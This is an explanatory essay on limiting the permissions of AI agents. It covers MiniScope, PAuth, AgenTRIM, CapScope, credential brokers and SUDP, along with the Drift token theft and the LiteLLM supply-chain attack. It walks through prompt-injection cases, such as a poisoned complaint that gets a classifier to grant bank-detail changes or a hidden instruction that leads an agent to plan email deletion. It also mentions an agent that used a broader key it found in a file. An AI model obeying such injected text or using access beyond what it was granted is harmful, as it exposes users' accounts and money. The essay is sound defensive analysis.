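Three other designs use different information to limit the agent's permissions. MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own plan. Suppose Alice asks her agent to find meetings mentioned in her email and add them to her calendar. The agent submits a list of the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes allow each call, calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the list, and prompts Alice to approve any she hasn't granted before. It then intercepts the agent's calls to her accounts and rejects any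 outside those scopes.

The calculation doesn't use a language model, so text in an email can't manipulate the result. Zhu and colleagues compared it with language models asked to choose the permissions, using invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Commercial models scored 70–83% for finding the minimum permissions, and open-source models scored 20–34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the time a request took. The method also found six existing connections between assistants and applications that requested more permissions than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation at rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

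MiniScope doesn't control what the agent does inside an approved scope. If a user lets the agent send email, it can send the wrong email. Zhu and colleagues accept this to avoid asking the user for permission more often.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which goes further by checking the details of every call. In the paper's example, a customer tells an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. A Rich Authorization Request could specify the payment amount, but nobody knows that amount until the agent has looked up the balance.

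Under PAuth, the customer signs the text of her request, and both banks receive it. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from it the call that the bank should expect. In simplified form, Chase expects this:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(customer)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from customer, to Citi card, balance / 4)
```

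Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so the agent can't alter it. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides by four. It accepts a payment of $300 to the Citi card. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the customer first.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in banking, office work, travel, team chat and shopping. After each task, they tried calls that it didn't justify, 634 in total, which changed amounts or recipients, used different tools or skipped conditions. PAuth caught all of them and would have asked the user about each one. With the original wording, it let 71 of the 100 legitimate tasks through without asking. After the researchers rewrote the unclear tasks, it let all 100 through. One original task, for example, told the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" of a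 chat program, and the rewritten version named the channels.

PAuth also requires each service that does its own checks to run a language model, at a cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests, and to read the customer's whole request. Chase would learn about her other errands if she put them in the same message, which is the loss of privacy that Flanagan worries about.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which tools an agent can see. The system audits the agent's tools before anyone uses the agent, then shows it only the tools each step requires. An agent summarising GitHub issues would never see a tool for deleting a repository, so it couldn't pick that tool after an error, which the agents in ToolPrivBench might do. But hiding some tools doesn't by itself determine how the agent uses the ones it can see.

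| Design | Basis for the limit | What it limits | Misuse that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | Task description, department and policy | Kinds of permission | Wrong use of a permitted kind |
| MiniScope | Agent's plan and user's approval | OAuth scopes | Unwanted calls within an approved scope |
| PAuth | Task text signed by the user | Each call and its details | Anything the signed text wrongly allows |
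| AgenTRIM | Current step of the task | Tools the agent can see | Wrong use of a visible tool |

These results can't be used to rank the designs, because the researchers measured different things. Noyan counted removed permissions, Zhu and colleagues measured how close a system came to the minimum, and Sharma and colleagues counted altered calls. PAuth's check is the most exact, but it also depends most on a fully specified request.

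### Who turns the request into permissions?

People like agents partly because agents accept vague instructions. If Alice writes "please sort out the complaint from Harlow Supplies", the job may require reading one invoice or issuing a refund. A person or program has to turn her request into exact permissions, and can guess wrong or be deceived.

Sharma and colleagues regard ambiguity as a separate problem. They argue that even if a user writes "transfer exactly $100 to Bob", OAuth gives the agent permission to transfer any amount to anybody, so a better system is worth having for clear requests. They are right about clear requests, but 29 of their 100 tasks weren't clear enough in their original form, and an office worker's real messages are probably vaguer than a benchmark's. Some experiments skip the step of translating a request into permissions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026)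 tests tokens limited to one task, but it uses lists of permitted actions that the researchers wrote beforehand. Such a test can show that a service enforces a list, but not that anyone can produce the right list from a user's message.

Language models are unreliable at choosing the permissions a task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making such a model stricter reduces the excess permissions but leaves out more of the needed ones. Noyan's settings show the same trade-off. The strictest left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed, while the most generous lowered that to 16% but more than doubled the unneeded risk.

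There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. Suppose Alice asks when a delivery will arrive. The agent could find out from the courier's message in her mailbox or from the company's order system. Either permission is enough and neither includes the other, so which is smaller depends on whether Alice's mail is more sensitive than the company's orders. MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. That rule is sensible when one scope contains another, but it is little help with a choice like this one.

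Deception is the more serious half of the objection, and it affects each design differently. Noyan warns that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". If Alice pastes the supplier's complaint into her request and the complaint contains a line about updating bank details, the classifier may grant permission to update them. MiniScope finds the minimum permissions for whatever plan the agent submits. If a hidden instruction has led the agent to plan to delete Alice's email, MiniScope will correctly identify the scope that deletion requires and request it from her.

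PAuth's translating model receives only the user's text and the tool descriptions, which keeps most hostile text away from it. This protection is weaker when a request refers to outside information, such as "the third address in my contacts file". The agent can look up the address, add it to the request, highlighted, and ask the user to sign the new version. If someone has tampered with the file, the user has to notice that the address is wrong. Sharma and colleagues count a user who carefully reviews every task among the things their system must trust.

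One defence is to set the limit on an agent's permissions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. CapScope, a design for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a ceiling for the whole task before repository files or tool output are available. Any helper agents get their permissions from within that ceiling, and an instruction hidden in the code comes too late to raise it. The drawback is that the ceiling is set without useful information from the same sources. An agent asked to fix a failing build may discover only from the error messages that the fault is in another repository, and somebody then has to extend its access.

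In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of such designs, Zhou and Zhang (2026) write that an agent may use facts from a document within its permissions, but reading the document shouldn't give it new ones. For example, the agent can use a trusted staff directory to find an approved recipient's address, but not to approve another recipient. With Alice's complaint, the agent may learn from the supplier's letter which invoice to look at, but only Alice or her company can decide that the job includes a refund.

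The objection limits what task-scoped permissions can achieve, but they are still useful. If a department's ceiling stays in place, a classifier fooled by Alice's supplier can at most give the agent everything her role allows, which many agents already have all the time. On every other task the agent has less access. An overly strict translation is more troubling in practice, because people whose agents fail at one task in five will ask for the broad token back. The approach therefore suits repetitive, clearly described work first, such as paying invoices, where a company can check the translation once and reuse it.

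### Keys held by a broker

Limits on an agent's permissions do little if it can find and use a key with broader permissions in a nearby file, as the agent at PocketOS did. A credential broker is a service that holds the keys and makes calls for the agent. For example, the agent might ask the broker for a list of open GitHub issues. The broker checks whether the agent is allowed to see them, adds the GitHub token to the request, sends it and returns the answer without the token.

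An injected instruction can't make the agent reveal a key it has never seen, and a thief who copies a conversation or log won't find the key there. The company can also replace a key in one place without changing any agent. MiniScope likewise keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and uses them only to forward permitted calls.

The broker hides the key from the agent but doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do with it. If the broker runs any database command the agent sends, the Supabase theft would still succeed, with the broker as a second confused deputy. The broker also helps only if the agent can't find another copy of the key. PocketOS would have had to put its Railway token in the broker and delete it from the file.

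The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, described in *SUDP* (2026), ties each use of a key to an operation that the user has approved. It involves three parties: the requester, which is the agent; the authorizer, who is the user; and the custodian, which holds the secrets. Suppose the agent concludes that Harlow Supplies should get £40 back on invoice 1187. A refund might go like this:

1. The agent describes the operation in a standard form: refund £40 on invoice 1187.
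2. Alice sees the description and signs it, together with a fresh value from the custodian that keeps anyone from presenting an old approval as new.
3. The custodian checks her signature and compares the requested operation with the one she signed.
4. If they match, the custodian briefly uses the billing system's key to make the refund.

If the agent asks for £400 instead, the custodian refuses, because that isn't what Alice signed. The agent never receives the key or any permission it could reuse. The billing system doesn't have to change, since it receives the same kind of credential as before. PAuth can also leave a service unchanged, but then a trusted proxy has to hold the OAuth tokens and check the calls in the service's place.

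With SUDP, Alice has to approve the refund separately, and if the agent makes 30 such calls a day, approval fatigue will set in. PAuth, by contrast, lets a user approve a whole task at once, including amounts that nobody knows yet. SUDP therefore seems best for a few serious operations, such as payments, deletions and changes to other people's access, while ordinary permissions cover the rest. Alice's signature also protects her only if the description she signs is complete. If it gave the invoice and the amount but left out the receiving bank account, the money could still go to a thief.

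### Why thieves like a store of keys

A broker puts keys that used to be spread across many files in one place, so an intruder who gets into it can take them all. Two recent incidents show how attractive such collections of keys are to attackers, although neither involved the kind of broker just described.

Salesloft, a sales-software company, runs Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Many of them had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens on 20 August.

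Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, later found that the attackers had entered Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens there. They didn't have to trick the chatbot or steal anybody's password. They then searched the exported records for more keys, such as passwords and Amazon cloud credentials, because people paste these into support requests. The internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

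LiteLLM, the target of the second incident, is open-source software that lets an application call many companies' language models through one interface. Some organisations run it as a central gateway that holds their keys to all those models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install software from. According to LiteLLM's maintainers, the added code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers where it ran and sent them to the attackers.

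Salesloft held the tokens of hundreds of companies, so a single break-in exposed them all. A company that runs its own broker would lose only its own keys in such a break-in. That would still be serious, but a thief would have less reason to try. The altered LiteLLM code, by contrast, stole whatever it found on each machine. Moving keys off developers' laptops and into a broker would have left less to steal there, but if the code had reached the broker, it might have found all of them. A broker should therefore use few outside components and be updated slowly and carefully.

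The harm from a theft also depends on what the stored keys can do. The Drift tokens worked for anyone who presented them and gave access to far more of a customer's records than any one website chat required. A broker that exchanges a well-guarded key for tokens that last a few minutes and cover one task leaves fewer useful tokens to steal, although the key itself could still be stolen. SUDP's custodian keeps its secrets sealed and uses them only while carrying out an approved operation. That should make a copy of the store much less useful to a thief, but an intruder who controls the custodian while it is working could still capture the secrets one at a time.

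Leaving the keys in scattered files isn't safe either. If 200 laptops each hold a copy of the same billing key, a thief needs to get into only one of them, and the company may not know which copy leaked. With a broker, the company has one machine to defend and one log to read. A broker is probably less risky for a company that can defend that machine well and also limits what each key stored there can do.
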